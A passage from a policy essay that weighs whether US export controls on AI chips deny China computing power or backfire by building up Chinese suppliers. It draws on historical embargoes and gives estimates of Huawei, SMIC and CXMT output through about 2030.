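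FDD says DeepSeek's flagship models relied on Nvidia chips from before the controls or on chips rented abroad. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) instead says DeepSeek's V3 and R1 used the H800, which Nvidia designed for China to comply with the first round of controls. Both accounts support the claim that DeepSeek needed American chips, but the second also suggests that the early rules denied China less than intended.

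Denial can fail even if Chinese chipmakers make no progress. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that more efficient algorithms, weak enforcement and a growing grey market have already undermined the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint. But leaky controls still raise costs, and an analyst quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* defends them on that basis, saying they impose "a large differential cost" on Chinese AI despite smuggling.

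According to the backfire argument, controls give Chinese suppliers a protected market and eventually end American leverage. The think tank ITIF (2023) bases its version on the high fixed costs of chipmaking. Suppose an American company and its Chinese rival each spend 100 to develop a new generation of chips and 1 to make each chip. The American company sells 90 chips and the Chinese company sells 10, so their average costs per chip are 2.1 and 11. If controls move 20 sales to the Chinese company, the averages become 2.4 and 4.3. The Chinese company's costs are still higher, but it has closed most of the gap and has more revenue to spend on the next generation.

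In this example, the controls help the Chinese company far more than they hurt the American one. The actual harm to American companies is disputed. Lawfare cites Federal Reserve researchers who found that chip controls cut American companies' market value by more than $150 billion. But a fall in share prices reflects what investors expect and does not show that companies spent less on research. While AI chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell elsewhere much of what it cannot sell to China. The harm would be greater if demand in the rest of the world weakened.

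The help to Chinese suppliers is easier to see. ITIF (2025) argues that these suppliers now have a stronger incentive to replace American products and a larger market in which to do it. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) goes further, judging that Huawei came back from earlier sanctions "arguably stronger". In February 2025 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies towards over 70% self-sufficiency in semiconductors. That target could leave out EUV machines and advanced memory, on which American leverage most depends.

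Both arguments depend on a guess about what China would have done without controls. The Cipher Brief describes China's pursuit of self-sufficiency as decades old, and the ZTE ban strengthened it in 2018. If Beijing would have replaced American chips anyway, controls make Washington lose only the extra years of influence that continued sales would have given it. If Chinese companies would otherwise have kept buying from Nvidia into the 2040s, the loss is much larger.

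### How both arguments can be right

Denial mainly concerns capability and backfire mainly concerns structure, so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence against the other. They also apply most strongly at different times.

| | Early 2030s | Late 2030s |
|---|---|---|
| **Denial** | Chinese labs are short of compute, trail American labs and still look for foreign chips | The United States keeps advantages it gained during the shortage, even if Chinese chips have improved |
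| **Backfire** | Chinese suppliers dominate their home market with weaker chips | Chinese chips compete abroad, and an American cutoff would cost China little |

An invented example shows how export controls can first reduce China's supply of compute and later increase it. Without controls, China would add 100 units of compute every year. With them, it adds 40 in 2026, and growing domestic production raises that figure by 10 each year. China reaches 100 units a year in 2032, having missed out on 210 units by then. After that, it adds more each year than it would have without controls, and it no longer needs American permission. If production raises the figure by only 5 a year, China doesn't reach 100 until 2038. In practice, the amount China would have bought without controls would also grow, so catching up would take longer.

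The denial argument would look wrong if, in the early 2030s, Chinese labs had as much compute as American labs or built equally good models with less. The backfire argument would look wrong if Chinese factories still could not make enough advanced chips in the late 2030s, after more than a decade of protected demand.

Both effects can also occur in a recent formal model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that Yoon and colleagues (2026) modelled export controls as a strategic game in which the target country can innovate and companies can evade the rules. In the model, very strict controls can backfire by speeding up the target country's innovation, while very lenient ones let evasion continue. The most effective controls lie between these extremes, with carefully chosen enforcement and compliance costs that companies can bear.

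This result depends on innovation responding to the strictness of the controls. If China would invest just as much under mild controls, tightening them would not speed up its innovation, and the case for moderation would rest on compliance costs alone. The model helps explain the disagreement, but identifying the best policy requires an estimate of how strongly innovation responds to the controls.

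### Which years matter

People who expect transformative AI soon tend to find denial more persuasive. The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* contrasts Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who predicted that extremely powerful AI could arrive by 2026 or 2027, with the technology analyst Ben Thompson. Thompson doubts that controls will work if the important advances take a decade or more, because China could build its own chip industry in the meantime. In the invented example, the 210 missing units matter most on Amodei's view, while the years after 2032 matter most on Thompson's.

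In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computing, which have uses across the whole economy. He argues that the country that gains most from such a technology is the one that spreads it through many industries, which can take decades. The later years could therefore matter even if the inventions come early. Germany led in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States spread new manufacturing methods more widely and became the leading economy. Ding attributes such successes largely to training ordinary engineers, since a few inventors cannot install a technology in thousands of firms.

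On this view, a gap of several months between the best American and Chinese models matters less than how many factories, hospitals and offices use AI well. Chip controls could still hold China back, because widespread use needs large amounts of compute for inference. But Huawei's chips are better suited to inference than to training, and open-weight models are cheap to adapt, so China may find it easier to spread AI than to lead in inventing it.

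Ding's theory rests on a few historical cases, and none of the technologies in them could do much of the research needed to improve itself. If AI can do that, as some forecasters expect, an early lead in compute could grow instead of fading.

Diffusion also crosses borders. A separate Lawfare article reports that Singapore's national model and the UAE's K2-Think both build on Alibaba's Qwen, and argues that restrictions on American AI push other countries towards open Chinese models. These countries face a version of the substitution condition too. If they think Washington might cut them off, they have a reason to adopt Chinese models even when American ones are better, and they can do so long before China can export enough chips to run them.

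## How past technology embargoes turned out

The denial and backfire arguments both depend on how quickly a country can replace technology it can no longer buy. Past embargoes and licensing disputes give some evidence. The Soviet bloc was still years behind in computing after almost four decades of Western controls, while South Korea took about a year to replace much of its Japanese supply of one chip material.

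### Soviet computing under CoCom

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which restricted strategic exports to Communist countries for 45 years. CoCom was not based on a treaty, and the United States was the only one of its 17 members to control re-exports, according to Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*. The National Academies' *Findings and Key Judgments of the Panel* describes CoCom's aim as keeping advanced technology from the Soviet bloc, or at least delaying its arrival there.

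The Soviet Union started close behind the leaders in computing. Its first stored-program computer ran in 1951, two years after Britain's (Goodman, *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, 1979). It then fell behind in production. Soviet factories made perhaps 3,000 of the M-20 and its transistorised successor in about 15 years, while IBM built more than 14,000 of its 1400 series between 1960 and 1963. In the late 1960s the Soviet bloc decided to copy IBM's System/360 so it could use IBM's software. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) compared when equivalent American and Soviet products first reached customers.

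| Technology | American lead in the mid-1980s |
|---|---|
| Memory chips | 3 to 5 years |
| Microprocessors | 4 to 6 years |
| 16-bit minicomputers | 4 to 6 years |
| Mainframes | 7 to 8 years |
| High-performance magnetic storage | More than 10 years |

The Soviet lag in mainframes grew by about four years after accounting for quantity, quality and value for money. The CIA expected the Soviets to fall further behind because the West and Japan were improving faster. In 1988 a National Research Council committee chaired by Goodman put the lag at five to ten years in many computer technologies, according to a news report in the SAILDART (1988) archive.

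It is hard to tell how much of this lag CoCom caused. The CIA mainly blamed Soviet institutions, including production quotas that rewarded quantity over quality, secrecy between research institutes and poor customer support. Moscow spent $10 billion on its computer industry between 1970 and 1975, according to Time, so money was not the main problem. Goodman describes an institute in Uzbekistan that kept an expensive new computer in a room without air conditioning, where it overheated. The institute's machines ran for three hours a day instead of the expected fifteen.

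A factory in Yerevan shows how little imported equipment could achieve by itself. In December 1976, a Japanese company handed over a complete plant for making plated-wire memory, with extensive documentation. The company itself had stopped making this type of memory that year. The plant was rated to produce 180 million bits in its first 18 months, but according to the CIA, it produced fewer than eight million because Soviet metals were of poor quality.

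Still, some purchases that broke the embargo were valuable. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine and a Norwegian state company supplied computer-controlled machine tools that helped the Soviet navy make its submarines quieter. The CIA also thought more complete factories or detailed production know-how could narrow particular gaps, at least for a time. Galeev and Sastry conclude that CoCom worked, although officials complained throughout the Cold War that it didn't. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that CoCom added to a lag that Soviet institutions would have caused anyway.

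The United States also lost sales to its own allies because of the controls. Finan's *Estimate of Direct Economic Costs Associated with U.S. National Security Controls*, a report for a National Academies panel, put the direct cost in 1985 at $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs. Of that, $5.9 billion came from lost exports to other Western countries and only $1.4 billion from lost exports to the Eastern bloc and China. American licensing was stricter and more complicated than that of allied governments, so Western customers bought elsewhere. The losses were heaviest for less advanced goods, which other countries could also supply.

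Finan considered the estimate low because it left out long-term effects. The Christian Science Monitor's *Battle once again joined over US limits on high-tech exports* reported that Richard Perle, the Pentagon official in charge of export controls, denounced the panel's study. Strict licensing could likewise cost American chipmakers sales in friendly countries today, though buyers there have few alternatives to the best American AI chips.

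### American satellites after 1999

In the 1990s, American-made satellites could fly on Chinese rockets if the president issued a waiver. After two launches failed, the American manufacturers Hughes and Loral allegedly helped a Chinese company find the causes, and Congress feared that their advice would improve Chinese missiles. In 1999, Congress placed commercial satellites under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules for weapons exports, and barred Chinese rockets from launching satellites with American parts.

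China built a large space industry despite the embargo. It completed Beidou, its own global navigation system, in 2020, and by 2023 it had more than 500 working satellites, the world's second-largest fleet. Pollpeter (2023), in *PRC Space and Missile Capabilities*, attributes this growth to Russian technology, but also to long-term planning, generous funding and a younger, better-educated workforce. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *The Final Frontier* (2025) considers China's progress a threat to American companies' ability to compete abroad. According to MERICS's *Orbital geopolitics*, China can supply its own radiation-hardened chips, but they still trail those of leading Western firms, and a lack of reusable rockets has kept its launches expensive.

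CSET's *Decoupling in Strategic Technologies* concludes from the satellite case that controls can delay a determined rival but not stop it permanently. The paper also finds that controls work best when only a few places make the technology, and become less effective as more suppliers learn to make it.

The cost of satellite export controls to American companies is disputed. From 2002, the French manufacturer Alcatel sold "ITAR-free" satellites, supposedly without controlled American parts. Its market share rose from about 10% in 1998 to over 20% in 2004, according to The Space Review, which estimated American losses since 1999 at $2.5 billion to $6 billion. An industry association cited by Breaking Defense estimated that American companies lost $21 billion in revenue between 1999 and 2009.

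The US share of satellite manufacturing fell from 63% in 1996–98 to 41% in 2002–05. By 2013 it had reached 69%, while the strict ITAR rules were still in force (Hoffner, 2020). Hoffner's *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* attributes much of the earlier fall to the collapse of the dot-com boom. A former senior Commerce official quoted in Via Satellite's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011) had called the lost share permanent. Alcatel's successor had abandoned its ITAR-free range by 2013, and investigators found that its most profitable model had always contained controlled American parts.

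The timing of satellite orders also weakens the case against the export rules. The industry counts revenue in the year a satellite launches, usually at least three years after the order. *U.S. Satellite Industry Reeling Under New Export Controls* (Los Angeles Times, 2000) cited a trade group's figure that the American share had fallen from 75% to 45% in nearly two years. If that figure counted launches, most of the fall came from orders placed before the rules changed.

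### Huawei's phone chips

BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, but TSMC could still manufacture chips that Huawei designed. BIS blocked this in 2020 by extending the foreign direct product rule, and TSMC stopped deliveries in September. Huawei had become the world's largest smartphone maker that year, but its phone sales then collapsed, and it sold its cheaper brand, Honor.

In August 2023, Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, whose main chip was made by SMIC using a 7-nanometre process (smaller numbers denote newer generations). BIS had put SMIC itself on the Entity List in 2020, with a policy that it would normally deny exports of items needed specifically to make chips at 10 nanometres or below. Within three years, Huawei had therefore found a Chinese manufacturer for chips of a generation that BIS had tried to stop SMIC from producing.

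The new chip was still one generation behind Huawei's best phone chip of 2020, which TSMC had made with a 5-nanometre process. It was two generations behind the 3-nanometre chip in the phone Apple released a few weeks after the Mate 60 Pro.

Huawei recovered quickly partly because it already had experienced chip designers and SMIC already owned advanced foreign machines. Chinese companies kept buying machines from ASML for years before the Dutch government restricted their export. Huawei had replaced TSMC with SMIC, which still depended on ASML. The case fits both theories, since the controls badly damaged Huawei's phone business for three years and also gave SMIC a large customer that had previously used TSMC.

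### Japan's controls on materials for South Korea

In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan began to require a separate licence for each shipment of three materials to South Korea. The materials were hydrogen fluoride, which cleans and etches chips; photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print them; and fluorinated polyimide, a film for displays. Japan said it was responding to weaknesses in South Korea's export controls.

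Korean companies replaced much of their Japanese hydrogen fluoride in about a year with supplies from domestic and other foreign producers. Advanced photoresists were harder to make, and Japan remained the main source. Samsung and SK Hynix kept their factories running, partly because Japan continued to approve shipments. Japan lifted the special requirements in March 2023, but by then its hydrogen fluoride producers had lost much of their Korean business.

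Japan never fully cut off supply, so the case shows more about the effect of a threat than the effect of an embargo. It supports the prediction that buyers who fear a cutoff will pay to switch suppliers, starting with the products for which a good substitute is easiest to make.

### What company data show

Histories of individual companies cannot separate the effect of a control from everything else that happened at the time. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York study *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a later version of *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, comes closer. It uses data on supplier relationships to identify American companies whose Chinese customers BIS had placed on one of its lists, and compares them with companies of similar size in the same industry that exported to China but not to listed firms. The main comparisons run from three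 years before a listing to three years after it.

| Outcome for affected American suppliers | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Relationships ended with unlisted Chinese customers | Up 50–75% |
| New Chinese customers | Down 60–68% |
| Share price over about 20 days, adjusted for market movements | Down 2.5% |
| Revenue | Down 8.6% |
| Operating profit | Down by 25% of its average |
| Employees | Down 6.6% |
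| Capital investment | No significant change |

American companies pulled back even from Chinese customers they could still legally supply. The researchers suggest that the companies feared further controls or worried that these customers would resell goods to listed firms. The percentages are based on small numbers, since an affected supplier gained on average only about 1.2 Chinese customers a year over the whole study period. The companies did not replace the lost Chinese business with new customers in the United States or allied countries.

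The share-price estimate covers 156 suppliers and 250 listings between 2010 and 2022. The average loss was $857 million per supplier, or about $130 billion in total. Many of the listed firms were in telecoms and transport, so the total includes more than the cost of AI chip controls. The study gives some support to the claim that controls weaken American companies, but the lack of a clear fall in investment suggests that the companies did not expect lasting damage. *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, a follow-up by Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli, found that American mutual funds also reacted by selling shares in exporters to China.

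Listed Chinese firms adjusted more easily. They lost American suppliers but found new Chinese ones, and their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. Revenue also rose at their existing non-American suppliers, especially those in countries allied with the United States.

These results show that Chinese firms found other suppliers, but not whether the new suppliers were as good. A firm that replaces an American component with a worse Chinese one appears in the data as having fully adjusted. The data on supply relationships end in the third quarter of 2023, less than a year after the first large package of AI chip controls. The results also measure the effect of listing particular companies, whereas the chip controls cover entire types of product.

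Han, Jiang and Mei (2024) used patents to measure how far the United States and China depend on each other's technology. According to Crosignani and colleagues, the study found that American controls encouraged Chinese innovation that relied less on American technology. But patents record inventions, and a country may not be able to manufacture what it invents. Goodman found a wide gap of this kind between Soviet science and Soviet products.

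### What made replacement fast or slow

| Case | What the controls restricted | Main alternatives | Time to replace | Quality of the replacement | Cost to the controlling side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet computing | Computers, parts and production equipment | Copies and smuggled machines | 7 to 8 years for each mainframe generation | Less reliable, and made in small numbers | $9.3 billion in 1985, mostly from lost sales to Western countries |
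| Chinese satellites | American satellites and parts, and launches of them | Russian help and a state programme | About 20 years to build a large, varied fleet | Strong overall, but behind in some chips and rockets | Disputed; American market share fell and recovered |
| Huawei phones | Chips from TSMC | SMIC, using foreign machines | 3 years | One generation behind the lost chip | American suppliers lost sales to a major customer |
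| Korean chip materials | Shipments without individual licences | Korean and other foreign producers | About 1 year for much of the hydrogen fluoride | Good enough for chip factories, but advanced photoresists still came mainly from Japan | Japanese producers lost Korean customers |

The number of inputs a country has to replace matters because it remains dependent until it has replaced the slowest one. If four necessary inputs take one, two, three and ten years to replace, the country remains dependent for ten years. Hydrogen fluoride was one such input. Huawei needed a new chip factory but could keep using foreign machines. Advanced AI chips made entirely in China would also need Chinese lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory.

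Chipmaking depends partly on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that engineers gain from doing the work and cannot fully write down. The Yerevan plant had documentation but not the reliable materials and working practices of a Japanese factory. Engineers learn from large production runs because they can quickly see which steps ruin the most chips. Companies outside the Communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA thought Soviet output was a hundred to a thousand times smaller. China has a much larger electronics industry to learn from, and Galeev and Sastry note that it has recruited specialists from ASML and TSMC.

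Allied governments can make substitution much slower by joining an embargo. The National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest* supported Cold War controls provided they were multilateral. The satellite rules were largely American, so China could still work with Russia. Chinese chipmakers could buy from ASML until the Dutch government imposed its own restrictions. Galeev and Sastry point out that CoCom already existed when transistors began to transform telecoms, whereas the United States has had to build its current coalition in the middle of a race. The Soviet Union also had no leverage comparable to China's over rare earths.

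A late substitute is worth less if the original keeps improving. If performance doubles every *d* years, the current leader outperforms a product that arrives *t* years late by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*). With a doubling time of four years, a three-year delay produces a gap of 1.7 times. If the doubling time is two years, the same delay produces a gap of 2.8 times, and a seven-year delay produces one of about 11 times. The hydrogen fluoride purity that chip factories need changes much more slowly, so Korean producers had a nearly fixed target. Soviet engineers, by contrast, made real progress but still fell behind IBM.

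### How far the comparisons apply to AI chips

AI chips improve faster than most goods in past embargoes, so a delay of the same length sets China back further. However, an AI lab can use domestic chips that would be uncompetitive in a phone, because it can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. A phone maker has to fit its processor into a small case with a small battery.

AI chips are harder to manufacture than phone chips because they are much larger, so each is more likely to contain a flaw. If a factory leaves an average of one flaw for every two square centimetres, scattered at random, about 61% of one-square-centimetre chips would be flawless, but only 5% of six-square-centimetre chips would be. Designers can make some flawed chips usable by switching off the damaged parts, but SMIC's success with a phone chip doesn't show that it can make large AI chips cheaply or in large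 numbers.

CoCom is a poor guide to how long the present controls will work because China also differs from the Soviet Union. Soviet users had little power to demand better machines, and Moscow restricted its engineers' foreign travel, while Chinese companies compete for customers at home and abroad. If Soviet institutions caused most of the Soviet lag, the same controls should slow China much less.

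AI may also speed up the design of new chips. The Soviet Union is a partial precedent. The CIA thought a lack of good computers was one reason the Soviets were slow to adopt computer-aided design, which in turn held back their computer industry. A shortage of AI chips could trap China in a similar cycle. But Chinese models are close enough to the frontier that Chinese chip designers may have AI tools nearly as good as their American rivals'. Those tools would help less with manufacturing, where SMIC would still need better machines and long practice with them.

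## How much computing power China can make for itself

SMIC can make a good phone chip, but China's computing power for AI depends on how many large chips it can produce, how much fast memory it can attach to them and how well the chips run. Chinese companies publish little of this information, so analysts estimate it from factory capacity, teardowns of finished chips and suppliers' accounts.

### From wafers to computing power

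A chip factory processes silicon in round wafers and cuts each wafer into rectangles called dies. An advanced Ascend chip contains two logic dies, which do the arithmetic, and several units of memory. To estimate output, analysts:

1. multiply the number of wafers by the number of dies that fit on each;
2. multiply by the yield, the share of dies that work;
3. work out how many chips the available memory could complete, and take the smaller number;
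4. multiply by the performance of each chip.

Die size strongly affects the first two steps. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, Huawei's main chip of 2025, the 910C, had logic dies of about 665 square millimetres, while those of the new Ascend 950 measure about 400. Suppose 70% of the dies a factory makes for a 137-square-millimetre phone chip are good, and its larger dies have the same number of flaws per square millimetre.

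| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Dies per 300-millimetre wafer | about 80 | about 143 |
| Share that work | 18% | 35% |
| Good dies per wafer | 14 | 50 |
| Chips per wafer | 7 | 25 |

At 25 chips per wafer, Huawei could make 1.5 million chips a year from 5,000 wafers a month. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) projected that SMIC would have capacity for 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres or below by 2026, and 80,000 by 2027. Yield is the least certain number in this part of the estimate, because analysts have to guess it. But even at a quarter of the yield assumed here, the same output would take 20,000 wafers a month, well within SMIC's projected capacity.

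High-bandwidth memory is scarcer than logic dies. Patel and colleagues at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis calculated that there would be enough logic dies for more than five million 910Cs in 2026. But each 910C needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and they expected CXMT to make only about two million stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips.

Memory estimates are very sensitive to assumptions about timing. Epoch AI treats forecasts of CXMT's yearly capacity as the rate it reaches in December, not the average for the year, and allows five months between starting a wafer and finishing a chip. These two assumptions cut Epoch's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM by three-quarters.

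For the last step, analysts often express performance in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a model from 2022) with the same peak speed. Peak speed overstates how well Huawei's chips perform, because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, cites a finding by DeepSeek's researchers that the 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, although the two chips are closer in peak speed.

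### Chinese output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Huawei's chips would have the computing power of 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's that of 23 million, which puts Huawei at slightly less than 4% of Nvidia's total. Allowing for uncertainty, the figure could be as high as 6%.

Much of this output still relies on foreign memory. The unit counts in the table below are from Epoch AI. The last column breaks down Epoch AI's total, counting each Ascend 950 as half an H100.

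| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Probably Chinese, and slower than HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Chips with foreign memory provide more than 40% of the computing power, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile of that memory to run out this year. Chips with Chinese HBM provide only about 0.5% as much computing power as Nvidia's. The 950PR adds more, but its slow memory suits it mainly to prefill, the stage of inference in which a model processes the user's question. Training a model or generating the answer requires faster memory.

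The count of 1.5 million chips matches what Huawei reportedly expects to ship, but it is hard to reconcile with the company's expected revenue. Huawei expects about $12 billion from AI chips this year, according to Tom's Hardware, or an average of $8,000 a chip. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the 950DT. If that is right, Huawei's other chips would have to sell for less than $5,000 on average. Either Huawei charges much less than analysts think, or it will ship fewer than 1.5 million chips.

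Huawei says supply limits its sales. Its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in a published question-and-answer session (Huawei, 2026) that the company could not meet demand in China and was sending only small volumes abroad. Huawei has an incentive to describe its products as sought after, but Xu was also explaining why it would forgo most foreign sales.

Several other Chinese companies design AI chips. Cambricon's are popular with ByteDance, and Baidu planned new chips for 2026 and 2027. Tom's Hardware describes Alibaba's Zhenwu 810E as broadly comparable to Nvidia's H20, which Nvidia weakened for the Chinese market, but with less than a quarter of the H20's memory bandwidth. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of Chinese output of AI computing power. The smaller designers compete with Huawei for memory from CXMT, so one company's growth can limit another's.

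### Where the 4% and 2% figures come from

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay that argues for tighter controls, puts Huawei's total processing performance at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These figures come from McGuire, who wrote after the Trump administration announced in December 2025 that it would allow H200 sales to China. McGuire multiplied each chip's performance, taken from the companies' published plans, by its assumed production.

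| Year | Huawei chips, median case | Huawei chips, high case | Nvidia chips | Huawei's share of Nvidia's performance, high case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 4.5 million | 5% |
| 2026 | 1 million | 2 million | 6.75 million | 4% |
| 2027 | 2 million | 4 million | 10.1 million | 2% |

The 4% and 2% come from McGuire's high case, which assumes twice the production of the median case. In the median case, Huawei's share starts below 3% and falls to 1% in 2027. The share falls in both cases even though Huawei makes more chips every year, because Nvidia also makes more chips and each new Nvidia generation is much faster.

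Epoch AI's estimate of the share for 2026 is nearly the same, though it counts fewer chips on both sides. Its forecast for later years is closer to McGuire's median case, with Huawei's output at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei uses only Chinese HBM. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI takes its forecasts of CXMT's capacity from SemiAnalysis, and McGuire also cites SemiAnalysis's production estimates. McGuire and Anthropic both favour export controls, but the choice of the high case works against their argument.

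### More optimistic forecasts for China

Investment banks and brokers expect much more of Chinese chipmakers. Forkast reports that Bernstein expects Chinese suppliers to meet 55% of the country's demand for AI chips by 2027, up from 17% in 2023, and domestic capacity to exceed demand by 2028. Morgan Stanley expects Chinese companies to supply 86% of a $67 billion home market in 2030, according to Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*.

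These forecasts measure a share of Chinese spending, while McGuire and Epoch AI compare Huawei with Nvidia's worldwide output. Chinese suppliers could have 86% of their home market and still make little computing power by American standards. Morgan Stanley's figure implies that Chinese suppliers will sell about $58 billion of chips in 2030. The 5.9 million chips Nvidia is making this year would sell for about $236 billion, at the roughly $40,000 each that Epoch AI assumes for a leading Nvidia chip.

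Bernstein's forecast for 2028 is harder to reconcile with the rest of the evidence. It would be right if "demand" meant what Chinese companies will buy at the prices and quality on offer, but that could be far less than they would buy if they could get Nvidia's best chips. The forecast would also be more plausible if "capacity" counted logic dies. According to Patel and colleagues, China could make tens of millions of those if SMIC made nothing else on its advanced lines.

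The brokers' figures are still the more useful ones for judging dependence, as opposed to capability.

### Huawei's plans

Huawei has brought forward the launch of its next generation of chips, which it had planned for the end of 2027. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that the 960DT will arrive in the first quarter of that year and the 960PR in the third.

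| Chip | Expected | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| 950DT | Large-scale supply from around the end of 2026 | 144 GB of memory at 4 terabytes per second |
| 960DT | Early 2027 | 288 GB at 9.6 terabytes per second |
| 970 | Late 2028 | Close to the peak speed of Nvidia's B200, from late 2024 |
| 980 | 2029 | No specifications yet |
| 990 | 2030 | First Ascend chip with stacked logic |

On this schedule, Huawei's chips would remain about four years behind Nvidia's. The memory figures for the 960DT come from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), and most of the other figures come from Epoch AI.

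The earlier launch of Huawei's 960 chips may not increase China's total computing power, though *China's AI superchip set to reshape the 'arms race'* (Thompson, 2026) suggests it could free China from American restrictions. The 960 generation should be about twice as fast as the 950, but the 960DT also carries twice as much memory as the full 950DT. If memory limits production, Huawei can use the same supply to make two 950DTs or one 960DT, with about the same total computing power. The newer chip is still an advantage because engineers have fewer chips to connect and keep running.

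Huawei designs its own memory packages for these chips, including the 950DT's HiZQ 2.0, but it still needs another company to make the memory dies. Epoch AI thinks CXMT may have built a custom design for the 950PR. Designing its own packages lets Huawei adapt a chip to whatever memory it can get, but it does not add to China's supply of HBM.

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD will connect up to 8,192 chips, and the company says its largest clusters can support a million. Huawei is deploying and testing a cluster with 256,000 cards. If the cards are 950DTs, the cluster has about as much peak computing power as 130,000 H100s and uses most of the 320,000 chips of that type in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026.

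Liao Heng, the chief scientist of Huawei's chip division, expects that over the next two years six or seven Chinese labs will train models that need clusters of about this size. Seven such clusters would take 1.8 million cards. Some of the first labs to get one could train a competitive model, but others will probably have to wait.

Linked chips can't use all of their combined computing power, because a chip does no useful work while it waits for data from another. In Nvidia's 72-chip rack, every chip can exchange data with any other at full speed. In Huawei's much larger system, data for a distant chip passes through shared connections that can become congested. Epoch AI considers large systems Huawei's strongest area, but notes that Huawei has not published measurements of how well they perform.

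### Lithography without EUV

Epoch AI expects the lack of EUV machines to hold SMIC to roughly 5-nanometre technology until at least the end of the decade. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's newest chips, Rubin, fits about 224 million. SMIC's next process should increase density by about 20%, but TSMC is also improving, so Nvidia would keep a twofold advantage.

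SMIC prints its chips mostly with foreign machines. Patel and colleagues note that an older ASML model, which China could still buy in 2025, can make 7-nanometre chips. Chinese alternatives are at an early stage. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reports that a Shanghai company delivered its first five immersion deep-ultraviolet machines in July 2026. The machines are part of a programme to make 28-nanometre chips, which are several generations behind what SMIC already makes on ASML's machines. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, compares Chinese production of five lithography machines a year with ASML's 130.

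China's EUV prototype had not produced any chips by August, James reports. In October, a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source that it said was 90% Chinese. It produces 15 watts, while ASML's production machines use several hundred. A dimmer source takes longer to expose each wafer, so a factory would need many more machines to make the same number of chips. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts mass production of the source three to five years away, between late 2029 and late 2031. A complete machine also needs extremely precise mirrors and moving parts, and factories then have to learn to use it. China could have working EUV machines around 2030, but that is an optimistic date. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) is similarly cautious.

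Huawei plans to pack transistors more densely without EUV by stacking one layer of logic on another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It aims to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. It is starting with phone chips, which are small and run cool. At the yields in the earlier example, about half of two-layer phone chips would work, but only 12% of stacks made from the Ascend 950's larger dies would. Huawei could improve on that by testing dies first and stacking only the good ones. According to Epoch AI, the export controls don't cover most of the machines that bond the layers, but they do cover some that China needs for stacks of three or more layers. Nvidia plans to stack logic in 2028, using denser dies than Huawei's.

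### High-bandwidth memory

CXMT has made progress on HBM this year. In August, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that it had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, the type used in Nvidia's H200. At the end of October, Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) cited two sources who said the company would start production even though as little as 20% of its chips were usable. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) puts the usable share at 20% to 30%, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix.

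A yield this low is unsurprising for a new product with many layers. If a stack has eight layers and each has an 85% chance of being good, only 27% of stacks work. If each has a 96% chance, 72% do. An improvement like this could nearly triple CXMT's output without starting more wafers.

CXMT is also expanding. SemiAnalysis, whose forecasts Epoch AI uses, expects it to start 30,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. With better yields and a small contribution from XMC, another Chinese memory maker, this expansion would reduce Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable HBM from 73 times to 11 times.

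Huawei would then have a different problem. Nvidia gets 2.7 times as much computing power as Huawei from each gigabyte of memory in 2026, and Epoch AI expects that to grow to about nine times by 2028 as Nvidia's chips get faster. The overall gap is the product of the two:

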